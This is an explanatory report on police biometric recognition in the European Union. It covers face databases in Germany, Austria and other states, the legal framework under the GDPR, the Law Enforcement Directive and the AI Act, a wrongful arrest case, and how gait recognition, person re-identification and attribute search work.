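# Police biometric surveillance in the European Union: face databases, body recognition and the legal limits

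## What police biometric recognition is and which laws govern it

In March 2023 police in Vienna photographed a man at a climate protest and later used software to compare the picture with a central police database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped. After a complaint by the digital rights group epicenter.works, Austria's data protection authority ruled in 2026 that the comparison was unlawful. The interior ministry said it would challenge the ruling.

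Biometric recognition is the automatic use of bodily or behavioural features, such as a face, a fingerprint or a way of walking, to identify someone or to find the same person again. European police have compared fingerprints for more than a century. Many forces now also compare faces from photographs and video, and some search footage for people by gait, build or clothing. In the European Union, this work is subject to two European rights texts, two EU data protection laws, the EU's AI Act and each country's police law. Which of them apply depends on who runs the search and for what purpose.

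### From a picture to a candidate list

A face recognition system compares lists of numbers, called templates, that it computes from images of faces. Software first finds the face in the image, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network, a program that has learned from many example photographs, then turns the face into a template, often several hundred numbers long. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. Systems that recognise gait or body shape do the same with other input, such as video frames of someone walking.

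The picture of the unknown person is the probe image, and the stored pictures or templates of known people form the reference database. The system computes a similarity score for each pair of templates. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them. For templates a and b it is

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The upper part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The lower part divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction counts. Scores run from −1 to 1, and two identical templates score 1. The score measures closeness on that system's own scale, so 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the pictures show the same person. A 0.7 from one manufacturer's product may correspond to a very different score from another's.

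Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. Suppose a probe image scores 0.71 against one stored person, 0.64 against another and 0.38 against a third. A threshold of 0.60 returns two people and a threshold of 0.70 returns one. Lowering the threshold makes the system less likely to miss the right person and more likely to return wrong ones. A human examiner then reviews the people returned, who make up the candidate list. An operator can also set the system to return a fixed number of top scorers, such as the best twenty, whatever their scores. Such a list is never empty, even when the wanted person is not in the database.

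Verification compares one person with one record, as when an automatic airport gate checks a traveller's face against the photograph in the passport. Identification compares a probe image with everyone in a database, so the risk of a false match grows with the size of the database. At a threshold where two different people wrongly match once in a million comparisons, one impostor in a million would get through the gate. If police used the same threshold to search 600,000 records for a person who is not among them, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^600,000, or about 45%. The calculation assumes that every comparison carries the same independent risk, which real systems do not guarantee, but it shows why a threshold that works well at a gate can be far too lax for a police search.

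EU law makes the same distinction. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists high-risk uses in Annex III, reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*. The list includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

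Police and regulators disagree about whether producing a candidate list counts as identifying someone. Austria's interior minister, Gerhard Karner, told parliament that comparing images digitally does not identify anyone, because a human always does that, according to VOL.AT's *Data Protection Advocates Criticize Use of Facial Recognition at Climate Demonstration*. The country's data protection authority treated the automated comparison itself as a particularly intrusive use of biometric data to identify a person uniquely, according to News.at's *Einsatz von Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo rechtswidrig* (2026). The authority's argument is stronger, because police run the comparison to learn a name and the examiner sees only the people the software has selected.

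### Live searches, recorded footage and unnamed people

In a live search, cameras in a street or station feed the software continuously. It makes a template of each face it detects, compares it with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts officers to any match within seconds, while the person is still near enough to stop. The AI Act calls this real-time identification. Searching a recording is post-remote identification. *Recital 17* of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describes this as comparison after a significant delay, using material such as pictures or closed-circuit footage that existed before anyone used the system on the people shown. The Vienna photograph falls into this category, and Karner maintained that the Austrian police make no real-time comparisons. The Act does not fix the delay in minutes, but its definition of real-time includes short delays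 so that a force cannot avoid the stricter rules by briefly holding back the video.

Police can follow an unnamed person between cameras without a reference database. Person re-identification software makes a template of someone in one recording, often from clothing, build or gait, and looks for close matches in footage from other cameras or times. This can show the person's route through a city or station without identifying them. Police can add the name later from one clear frame of the face, a card payment or a ticket. The AI Act's definition of remote biometric identification presupposes a reference database, so it covers this kind of tracking less clearly than a face search, although the tracking can reveal as much about a person's day.

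### What each layer of law decides

The most general legal limits come from human rights law. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more member states. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as preventing crime. People who have found no remedy in their national courts can take the state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

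The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states when they implement EU law. Article 7 protects private life, and Article 8 separately protects personal data. Under Article 8, data must be processed fairly, for specified purposes and on a basis laid down by law, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. People also have a right of access to data about themselves, and the man in Vienna learned of the face comparison only by using it. Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must be provided for by law, leave their essence intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a genuine public aim.

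The Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), turns these broad tests into specific conditions for police and criminal justice bodies. Under Article 8, processing is lawful only if a police task requires it and EU or national law provides for it. A national law must state at least the objectives of the processing, the data to be processed and the purposes. Article 10 is stricter for biometric data used to uniquely identify a person. Their use must be strictly necessary, meaning that no less intrusive means would serve the purpose, and there must be safeguards for the people concerned.

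Each member state must write a directive's conditions into national law, as France did in Chapter XIII of its Data Protection Act, and may set higher safeguards. The directive itself gives police no powers. National police law determines what officers may do, including for which offences, in which database and with whose approval. The dispute in Vienna is about national police law, because the authority found that no Austrian law adequately covered the comparison.

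The AI Act regulates biometric systems and some ways of using them. It bans certain practices and places duties on the companies that supply high-risk systems and the bodies that use them. It does not give police the power to use these systems, so a force can buy a fully compliant system and still search unlawfully with it. Annex III lists biometric systems only where other EU or national law permits their use. Article 2(7), as amended in 2026, leaves the GDPR and the Directive unaffected apart from two narrow provisions, on correcting bias and on supervised testing.

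### Why the GDPR leaves out most police work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law, but Article 2(2)(d) excludes most police work. The exclusion covers processing by "competent authorities" to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences, to carry out criminal penalties, or to protect against threats to public security. The Law Enforcement Directive defines its scope in nearly the same words. The EU adopted both laws on 27 April 2016 so that the Directive would cover what the GDPR excludes.

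A separate law makes practical sense because much of the GDPR assumes that a company can tell people in advance what it will do with their data and often ask their consent. A suspect cannot freely consent to a police search, and advance notice would defeat many investigations.

*Law enforcement Directive*, a guide by the French data protection authority, CNIL, explains that the Directive applies only if two conditions are met. The processing must serve one of the purposes just listed, and a competent authority must carry it out. A competent authority is a public body with those tasks, or another body to which national law has given public powers for them. Police work at demonstrations is covered, even before officers know whether anyone has committed an offence. If either condition fails, the GDPR normally applies.

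A shop that runs face recognition against known shoplifters has a crime-related purpose, but it is not a competent authority, so the GDPR governs its cameras. The same applies to a railway or bus company unless national law has entrusted it with police powers. When a shop or transport company gives a recording to the police, the GDPR covers the handover and the Directive covers what the police do with it.

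Image-search companies also fall under the GDPR, even when their customers are police forces. Clearview AI, an American company, reportedly holds more than 30 billion facial images from around the world. In May 2023 the Austrian data protection authority found that it had infringed the GDPR and ordered it to erase the complainant's data, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria in October 2025, as reported in Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). If a police officer uploaded a picture to such a service, the GDPR would cover the company's collection of images and the Directive would cover the officer's search.

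The GDPR applies to the police when they process personal data for purposes unrelated to crime or public security. It covers personnel files, for example, and the use of fingerprints or faces to let staff into a building, because the force is then acting as an employer. Under Article 9 of the Directive, the GDPR also applies to any other task that national law gives the police outside law enforcement. Europol and the EU's other agencies follow separate rules because the Directive does not cover EU bodies.

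### When each law began to apply

| Date | Law | What applies from then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 1953 | European Convention on Human Rights | Article 8, for the first states to ratify |
| 1 December 2009 | EU Charter | Binding force |
| 6 May 2018 | Law Enforcement Directive | Deadline for national laws |
| 25 May 2018 | GDPR | The whole regulation |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | Definitions and bans, including the limits on live identification by police |
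| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Most penalties; rules on supervisory bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | General date of application |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk duties for remote biometric identification, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act | Latest date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already on the market |

Article 63 of the European Union directive set the 2018 deadline. *Article 113, EU AI Act* originally set 2 August 2026 as the general date and listed the exceptions.

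The "digital omnibus", the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the duties would have begun. For the uses in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, the duties now start 16 months later, on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that fall under EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. The legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

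The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, as well as the authorisation rule for police searches of recorded material. Until December 2027, a person who objects to a search like the one in Vienna therefore has to rely mainly on the Directive and national law. The delay does not affect the Act's original bans, so the limits on live identification have applied since February 2025. New bans on sexual deepfakes began on 2 December 2026.

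Systems that were on the market before the new start date have longer to comply. The high-risk rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly or, if they are intended for public authorities, by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model came on the market, so a police force could buy another copy of an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 and still use the extra time. The 2030 deadline was in the original Act, but the omnibus moved the cut-off for older systems, so more police software will qualify. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year of full effect, but the 2030 deadline may matter more for police databases.

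### The national security exclusion

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state alone, and none of the three EU laws covers it. The Directive and the GDPR do not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems insofar as they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body supplies or uses them.

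Whether the AI Act covers a system depends on what it is used for, regardless of which agency uses it. Under recital 24, which the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, a system sold for law enforcement falls outside the Act when it is used for national security, even by a police force. Conversely, an intelligence service's system comes under the Act once police use it to look for a burglar.

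Critics doubt that anyone can draw this line in practice. According to *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, member states first tried to write an exception this broad into a draft ePrivacy Regulation in 2021, in response to a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that telecoms companies storing customer data for security services remained under EU law. The Court's case law separates a threat to national security, which must be genuine and present or foreseeable, from the general and permanent risk to public security. The article argues that nobody can turn this distinction into time limits, especially when a company first puts a system on the market, and that security services and police increasingly work together. The objection is strong where one force handles both national security and policing and keeps a single database.

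Governments can cite a treaty to support a national security exemption, but the Court of Justice has held that invoking national security is not enough to escape EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope. Article 8 lists it among the aims that can justify interfering with private life, but the state must still show that the interference had a basis in law and was necessary.

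## How police search a national face database

A police investigator decides whether a case justifies a face search and chooses the picture to use. The software returns faces from the database, and specialists examine them. The investigator, a prosecutor or a judge then decides what to do about anyone the specialists pick out. A mistake by any of these people can put the wrong person under investigation, however good the software is.

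### The steps of a search

The conditions for starting a search differ sharply between neighbouring countries. Austrian police may search only when they are investigating an intentional offence that a criminal court could punish and the face is their only lead. Interior minister Karner (2024) gave both conditions in a written answer to parliament, *Falsche Beschuldigung aufgrund fehlerhafter Gesichtserkennung*. The 2023 searches concerned offences ranging from theft and criminal damage to murder.

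German police can search for an unidentified suspect even over an insult or shoplifting, according to *Facial recognition number of persons identified in Germany doubles annually* (2021). *Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung*, a doctoral thesis in law (Hahn, 2025), confirms that police do not reserve the system for serious crime. Section 98c of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the general rule on comparing police data, requires only an initial suspicion of some offence and contains no procedural rules or controls, so an investigator can start a search without asking a judge.

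The investigator next chooses the probe image, often a frame from a surveillance camera or a phone. Hahn points out that it frequently shows the suspect entering or leaving the scene rather than committing the offence. Police therefore judge whether the person in the picture is the offender before any comparison, and the software cannot correct that judgement. If the frame shows a customer who left the shop a minute before the thief, a perfect match leads police to the customer. If the image shows several people, someone also has to select the right face and crop the picture around it.

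In Germany, the police force sends the image through a download link to an office with access to GES, the face recognition system of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), where staff upload it. In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, the image goes through a quality check before the software computes a template, according to the Swiss federal government. The check matters because a dark or half-covered face may still produce a template, which will still resemble someone's in the database. Austria's criminal police can track how masks, lighting and image quality affect the scores, according to Karner.

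The comparison itself takes less than a second in Germany, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026). Nobody intervenes at this step, but the manufacturer has already trained the network, and the police agency has already chosen the threshold or the length of the candidate list. When Fraunhofer IGD tested four commercial products with images from the BKA for *Evaluation of biometric systems for identifying individuals*, each returned 100 candidates from about 4.8 million portraits of some 3 million people. At most one of the people on such a list can be the right one, so the specialists mostly reject candidates.

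GES ranks the candidates by similarity, and at least two photographic experts then check the result. Only trained experts may work with the system on their own. They first receive practical instruction at a state criminal police office, then take a ten-week introductory course at the BKA. The outcome may be a "hit", which the authorities also call an indication of identity, or an "investigative lead", which means the experts found a similarity or something unusual but no direct hit.

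A second expert protects well against one person's mistake but less well against a lookalike, because both experts see only faces that the software selected for their resemblance to the probe image. The BKA intends to move about 50 staff out of face recognition by the end of 2026. It considers manual comparison increasingly unnecessary apart from the final check that the AI Act requires, so more will depend on that check.

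### From a match to an arrest

The specialists report to the investigator, who decides what to do next. In Austria the report contains a warning that the result is not an identification and only allows further inquiries. Any further measure needs an order from the public prosecutor and sometimes court approval. Karner told parliament that police never use coercive measures based on the comparison alone. The ministry made the warning more prominent after police accused the wrong man, whom the parliamentary papers call David P.

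On 2 June 2023 the software matched a surveillance image with P. at a score of 76.64%. Police then showed photographs of a known group of offenders to an employee of one of the shops, who picked out P. without hesitation. Detectives and the public prosecutor's office in Graz compared the pictures themselves and concluded that the man was almost certainly P. His earlier convictions were for similar offences. The authorities issued a European arrest warrant, and on 26 October 2023 officers arrested him at the Serbian-Hungarian border. epicenter.works, apparently describing the same case, says he spent two months in prison.

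The case formally met the rule that no arrest may rest on the match alone, but most of the additional evidence depended on the match. The software had picked P. because he looked like the man in the video, so a witness and officials who also judged by appearance were likely to agree. The convictions added little, since police had drawn P. from a file of people they had already registered, many of whom will have a record. Evidence that did not depend on his appearance, such as a fingerprint, a phone's location or an alibi, would have tested the match properly. Karner's answer includes one item that might be such evidence, which is that the addresses on file had mostly been used to register cars used in the offences. It does not explain how the cars connected P. to the crime.

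Members of the liberal party NEOS later told the Austrian Parliament that the interior and justice ministries had given considerably different match scores for the same comparison. Because the score is not a probability, the difference matters little for judging the match, but it matters more to anyone who later has to reconstruct what the police knew when they asked for the warrant.

### Germany

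GES searches photographs from INPOL, the information system that the federal and state police share. GES has run since 2008, and the BKA introduced a new version in September 2024. According to the Bundesregierung's *Umfang der polizeilichen Datenhaltung 2026* (2026), the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, the face recognition file held 7.5 million images in June 2026. Monroy's *Eine Million Menschen in Deutschland in größter Polizeidatenbank ausgeschrieben* (2026) gives 7.6 million images of about 5.7 million people. Hahn's figures for 2023 were 6.7 million portraits of about 4.6 million people, so the database gained roughly a million people in three years.

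Some of these people are suspects, convicted offenders, or people police have arrested or are looking for. The rest, more than half, are asylum seekers, including those whose applications have failed. The authorities store every asylum applicant's photograph, whether or not police suspect them of a crime. GES does not search photographs from passports, identity cards or driving licences. A refugee who has never broken a law will therefore be in the database, while a German citizen who has never dealt with the police is very unlikely to be.

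State criminal police offices, the Federal Police, customs and the domestic intelligence services can all have pictures compared with the same collection, so it serves both policing and intelligence work. Officers can also send queries from their phones through an app that the police in Hesse developed with the BKA.

The number of searches has risen steeply. Criminal police made about 121,000 in 2024 and 313,500 in 2025. The Federal Police, who guard borders and railways, made about 30,000 in 2025, roughly half as many again as the year before. Results have not grown at the same pace:

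| Force and year | Searches | People identified | Share | Further investigative leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal police, 2024 | 121,000 | 1,385 | 1.1% | about 11,000 |
| Criminal police, 2025 | 313,500 | 1,833 | 0.6% | about 22,000 |
| Federal Police, 2025 | about 30,000 | 5,328 | about 18% | about 6,000 |

The figures come from the interior ministry's answers, as reported in *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police*, and the shares are calculated from them. The counts may include repeated searches with the same image and several frames from one video, so the true share per case is probably higher. But the share could also have dropped among the criminal police because the system is now quicker and easier to access, so officers use it in weaker cases. The published totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

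The Federal Police probably have a much better rate because they appear to use GES mainly for migration control at Germany's internal borders, where a person they stop has a fair chance of being among the millions of asylum seekers on file. Their hits rose from 2,113 in 2023 (*New police technology in Germany*, 2024) to 5,328 in 2025. Many of those hits may have identified a traveller without solving a crime.

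National totals also miss some searches. Hahn notes that Bavaria's criminal police office and other state forces have their own systems. A 2021 report for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament describes one example, the Videmo 360 software that Hamburg's police used around the protests against the 2017 G20 summit.

### Austria

Austria's police have used facial recognition since the end of 2019. They search the central file of people whom the authorities have photographed and fingerprinted for identification, which covered 676,465 people on 8 March 2024. The federal and state criminal police offices and the directorate for state protection and intelligence use the system. They do not compare pictures with those on social media.

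Austrian police searches grew from 89 in 2019 to 1,079 in 2020 and 2,818 in 2023, according to Karner. The 2023 figure is about 31 searches per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with roughly 410 in Germany in 2025. Double counting inflates the German figure somewhat, and the years differ, but these problems are too small to explain the whole gap. Austria's requirement that the police have no other lead probably explains part of it.

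Karner credited the system with tracing unknown offenders in more than 1,000 cases by April 2024. The ministry had counted 7,086 searches by the end of 2023, so roughly one search in seven seems to have led to a suspect. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025), written by a Eurojust lawyer in a personal capacity, cites an early count of 581 uses that identified 83 suspects, also about one in seven.

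In 2024 the ministry planned to connect the system to the central register of foreign nationals and saw no need to change the law first. The connection would make the Austrian database more like the German one, in which people are searchable because of their immigration status. The data protection authority's 2026 ruling on the Vienna protest search makes it hard to maintain that the law doesn't need to change first.

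### France, the Netherlands, Italy, Hungary and Spain

The available figures for these countries are older and mostly concern database size. Tracol gives 8 million photographs for France, 17 million for Italy and 30 million for Hungary. The same article gives 5.5 million for Germany, well below the 6.7 million that Hahn reports for 2023, so its figures probably date from several years before it was published. They are useful for rough comparison but not as current counts.

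French police and gendarmes have run face searches in the TAJ, a national file of criminal case histories, since 2012. The decree that created the file allows it to hold photographs suitable for face recognition software. The file includes people whom police have treated as suspects, including some who have not been convicted.

The Dutch system, CATCH, dates from 2016. Police use it to compare images from surveillance cameras with photographs of suspects and convicted people. In July 2021 they deleted 218,000 photographs that they should not have included, and more than 2.65 million remained at the end of that year. Without the deletion, the collection would have been about 8% larger. Until then, the people in those photographs could have appeared on a candidate list even though the police had no proper basis for keeping their pictures in the database.

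Italian police have used SARI Enterprise since 2018 to search recorded images. The system draws on the national file of people police have photographed and fingerprinted, including migrants as well as suspects.

Hungary's national register of facial images, set up by a 2015 law, includes photographs from identity documents. It holds 30 million photographs, about three for each of the country's roughly 9.5 million inhabitants, which is more than custody pictures alone could plausibly account for. The Greens/EFA report called the Hungarian infrastructure unprecedented in scale and warned that legal scrutiny had fallen behind it. Separate Hungarian rules govern when police may use face recognition.

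Spain's system is called ABIS (automated biometric identification system). Tracol lists Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Romania as states expected to join the 16 whose police already compared recorded images. The list comes from the Greens/EFA report of October 2021, so it doesn't show whether Spanish police use ABIS today.

| Country and system | In use since | Size | Whose faces | Source of size |
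|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, GES | 2008 | 7.5 million images (2026) | Suspects, convicted and wanted people, all asylum seekers | Bundesregierung |
| Austria | End of 2019 | 676,465 people (2024) | People photographed for identification | Karner |
| France, TAJ | 2012 | 8 million images (before 2025) | Mainly suspects and convicted people | Tracol |
| Netherlands, CATCH | 2016 | 2.65 million images (2021) | Suspects and convicted people | Tracol |
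| Italy, SARI Enterprise | 2018 | 17 million images (before 2025) | Suspects, convicted people, migrants | Tracol |
| Hungary | 2016 | 30 million images (before 2025) | Most of the population | Tracol |

The French or Italian total cannot be compared directly with the Austrian one, because images and people are different units and one person may have many photographs on file.

### Police files and population registers

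A search of a police file cannot find a first-time offender, because the file has no photograph of them. Any candidates the search returns will be the wrong people. A population register is far more likely to contain the right person, and it can also help police identify a dead or injured person who has no police record.

A search of a larger database also returns more lookalikes. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a search of 30 million photographs would return about 30 false matches on average. A search of Austria's database of 676,465 people, with one photograph each, would return fewer than one. A force that searches a population register therefore has to set a stricter threshold or have examiners reject more faces.

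Police face searches affect some groups more than others. Hahn argues that police stop some ethnic minorities more often, so their members are more likely to become suspects and be photographed. They then face a greater chance of a false match, and some software also makes more mistakes with their faces. Even when matches are correct, an asylum seeker who commits an offence on camera is much more likely to be caught than an equally guilty person whose face is not on file, according to a passage quoted in *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police*. The resulting convictions can then seem to justify more stops.

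A population register spreads this burden more evenly, but it makes nearly every adult a permanent candidate in criminal searches. Many people would find that worse, and spreading the burden evenly does little to justify an unnecessary search. A person wrongly matched in a police file may have a record that seems to confirm the match, as David P. did. Most people in a population register have no such record, so detectives may notice sooner that nothing else fits.

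The separation between police face databases and civil registers, such as those for passports and driving licences, is mainly a matter of law and infrastructure. Hahn reports that searching German passport or driving licence photographs would be technically possible, though not with the present systems. In exceptional situations, German police can already obtain a single photograph from such a register to check one person's identity.

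### What the solved cases can show

Austria's claim of more than 1,000 solved cases is the most specific among these countries, and the rules give it some support. If police really search only when they have nothing but a face, many of those cases would probably have gone unsolved without the system. Investigating units also report back to the federal criminal police on whether a search led them to the offender. Karner's conclusion that practically none of the offenders could have been found otherwise goes further than the evidence. The total does not show how many would have been identified through a later arrest, a witness or a public appeal, and the ministry did not compare the results with similar cases in which police made no search.

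Tracing a suspect also does not prove an offence. In the Vienna protest case, the software apparently found the right man, but the investigation ended because there was no criminal wrongdoing. A list of successful identifications could include him, and could also have included David P. for several months, until the authorities recognised their mistake.

The official figures do not show how often such mistakes happen. When Parliament asked Karner for the number of false positive matches, he replied that there were none, again arguing that the comparison does not identify anyone. By that definition the system could never produce a false match. Yet the ministry counts correct matches as successes of the system. To be consistent, it would have to attribute both correct and false matches to the software, or both to the investigators.

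German figures have a similar gap. Hahn found no evaluation of GES's basic performance or of the investigations that relied on it. The "hits" and "investigative leads" record what specialists concluded about a picture, and the totals do not show how many people courts later convicted or how many the police questioned for nothing. To find out, the BKA or an auditor would have to follow a sample of searches to the end of each case, including those in which the person on the list turned out to have been somewhere else.

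## How police search for people by gait, body shape and clothing

A face search needs a usable picture of a face, and surveillance cameras often fail to provide one. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers outdoors from up to 100 metres away. Without a zoom lens, a face at that distance measured about 18 by 22 pixels, with four pixels between the eyes. Four leading face recognition systems had equal error rates of 37% to 44% when they compared such images from a third-floor camera with good phone pictures of the same people. This is the error rate at the setting where a system accepts wrong pairs as often as it rejects right ones, so 50% would be no better than guessing. With a zoom lens, the same systems missed at most 2.5% of the true matches from the same distance.

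Detectives had little use for face recognition in video, partly because offenders cover their faces, according to *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), a report by three French inspectorates. Detectives can instead search for people by other features. Gait recognition compares how people walk, person re-identification compares their whole appearance, and attribute search filters footage by a description such as "red jacket, backpack".

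### Gait recognition

Gait recognition software turns a video of someone walking into a template. It first finds the person in each frame and tracks them between frames, so that it does not confuse two people who cross paths. It then reduces each frame to a simple description of the body. The most common is a silhouette, a white shape on a black background, which removes colour, texture and surroundings. Other systems record the estimated positions of the hips, knees, ankles and other joints.

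A newer approach fits a jointed three-dimensional model of a body to the picture. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each frame with 184 numbers, 76 for the body and 108 for the hands, which represent how the joints bend but not the person's outline.

A neural network then analyses how these descriptions change over time. Duan and colleagues' network groups the 184 numbers by body part and learns how the parts relate to each other within each frame, as when the arms swing with the legs. It then analyses how the pose changes across the clip and produces one template for the body and one for the hands. DeepGaitV2, a widely used silhouette system, produces 16 templates, each for a different part of the figure.

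Developers train the network on walks by people whose identity they know. A common method takes three clips at a time, two of the same person (a and p) and one of somebody else (n), and computes a penalty:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two templates and m is a margin. If two clips of the same person are 0.5 apart, a stranger's clip is 0.6 away and the margin is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, which reaches zero once the stranger's clip is farther away than the same person's clip by at least the margin. The formula does not require the network to use the person's walk, so if every clip of a person shows the same long coat, the network can lower the penalty by learning the coat's outline.

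To identify an unknown person by gait, the software needs a database of recordings of known people walking. The databases that German and Austrian police search for faces hold still photographs, which don't show how a person walks. Komaty and colleagues considered it impractical for travellers to record a good sample of their gait when they register remotely, so they used ordinary surveillance footage as the reference. Police are therefore more likely to compare a person's gait with videos of a few suspects, or to look for the same unidentified person in other footage.

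### How clothes, bags and camera angles affect gait recognition

Researchers compare gait systems on shared collections of video. Four of these collections appear in *DPAGait* (2026): CCPG, with 200 people in varying clothes; SUSTech1K, with 1,050 people filmed outdoors; Gait3D, with 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras; and GREW, with about 26,000 people. The usual measure is rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the closest stored walk belongs to the right person. On GREW, a 2019 method called GaitSet put the right person first in 46.3% of searches and among the first ten in 70.3%, according to *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026).

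Scores for a single system vary greatly with the conditions. The table gives the rank-1 accuracy on SUSTech1K reported in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) for its new method, α-Gait-S, and for Gait-TR, a 2023 method that uses joint positions.

| Condition | α-Gait-S | Gait-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 91.1% | 33.3% |
| Bag | 87.2% | 31.5% |
| Carrying an object | 85.3% | 30.4% |
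| Umbrella | 89.5% | 22.7% |
| Uniform | 88.8% | 34.6% |
| Partly hidden | 92.7% | 44.9% |
| Changed clothing | 64.0% | 21.0% |
| Night | 28.2% | 23.5% |
| Overall | 86.3% | 30.8% |

Bags, umbrellas and other carried objects lowered the newer method's score by no more than six percentage points. Changed clothing lowered it by 27 points, and at night the method found the right person in little more than a quarter of searches. Its overall score is still 86.3% because the test contains relatively few of the hardest recordings. The score would be about 78% if each condition had equal weight, but neither average is much use to an investigator working on a robbery at night.

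*Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* reports that Origins, another new method, scored 64.8% with changed clothing on the same collection. Changes of clothing reduce accuracy less when developers train for them. On CCPG, α-Gait-S found the right person in 82.8% of searches after a complete change of clothes, 89.0% after a change of top and 84.6% after a change of trousers. Its average on CCPG was 87.3% under the scoring rules usual for gait research and 95.1% under rules from re-identification research, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which rules were used.

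SkeletonGait, a 2024 method that draws the joints and limbs as an image, scored only 40.4% on CCPG after a complete change of clothes, even though clothing should affect joint positions less than outlines. Software estimates joints only roughly from ordinary video, and joints leave out much of the build and outline that help to tell people apart. The best gait systems therefore probably get some of their accuracy from body shape and clothes rather than from the walk.

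Komaty and colleagues concluded that current face and gait systems fail at low resolution and from raised viewpoints. They kept one ordinary walk per person as the reference, then several weeks later filmed the same people walking normally, talking on a phone, carrying a bag and wearing a different jacket. One camera stood 9 to 10 metres above the ground, about where a surveillance camera might hang, and the software always had to compare walks in different directions. The group they filmed was small and mostly light-skinned, so the test can show that a system fails under these conditions but not how often it would fail in a city.

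Combining several features helps but does not remove the problem. FarSight, a system that Michigan State University developed for a US intelligence research agency, combines face, gait and a three-dimensional body model. In one test by the US standards institute NIST, it beat every other system on poor footage taken from hundreds of metres away. A second, wider NIST test revealed limitations. Biometric Update's *Whole-body biometric recognition* reports that the project's leader, Xiaoming Liu, said performance drops considerably when the camera angle is very steep, when warm weather makes the air shimmer, or when the person is more than a kilometre away.

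Rank-1 tests also usually assume that the right person is among the stored walks, which police cannot take for granted in a real search.

### Person re-identification

Person re-identification needs no reference database. An operator selects a figure in one recording, and the software finds every person in the other recordings, crops each one out and turns the crop into a template of the whole figure. The template can reflect the colour and pattern of the clothes, the build, the hair and anything the person carries. The software then ranks the other figures by their similarity to the selected one, and the operator decides which of them show the same person.

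Re-identification software differs from silhouette-based gait software mainly in using colour. In the tests for *BarbieGait* (2026), the researchers trained re-identification software on eight colour images from each clip and gait software on 30 silhouettes. Their new method, GaitCLIF, scored 97.1% on CCVID and 74.1% on MEVID, two collections in which people change clothes between recordings, compared with 93.2% and 69.9% for DeepGaitV2. CCVID shows people walking towards the camera, while MEVID comes from many indoor and outdoor cameras and is closer to the footage police would have.

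Errors add up along a route. If software picks the right figure 74% of the time when someone passes from one camera to the next, a route past four cameras involves three steps, and the chance that all three are right is 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74, or about 41%, assuming the errors are independent. An operator can catch some errors, for example by ruling out anyone who could not have covered the distance in time. But once the operator accepts a wrong figure, the software finds more footage of that person, and the resulting route can look coherent.

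Police usually want to follow someone for minutes or hours, and most people wear the same clothes for that long, so tests in which people change clothes are harder than much real use. But systems that rely on clothing have difficulty telling people apart in a crowd of football supporters or among workers in uniform, where many people look alike from behind.

### Attribute search

Attribute search lets police look for a person using only a witness's description, without a reference database or a picture of them. The investigator chooses filters, and the software shows the parts of the footage in which somebody matches them.

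BriefCam, made by an Israeli company that Canon has owned since 2018, is the best-documented example in European policing. According to Duthe and colleagues, the investigator first loads seized recordings. The software detects every moving object, notes the time and sorts the objects into classes such as people, cars and bicycles. It can also show movements from different times together, condensing hours of footage into a few minutes. The investigator then selects one or more filters from a fixed list, such as man or woman, adult or child, colour, type of clothing, hat, mask, bag and direction of travel. Each result is a small picture with a time that links to the original sequence. Investigators put the original images in the case file and leave out the software's processed version.

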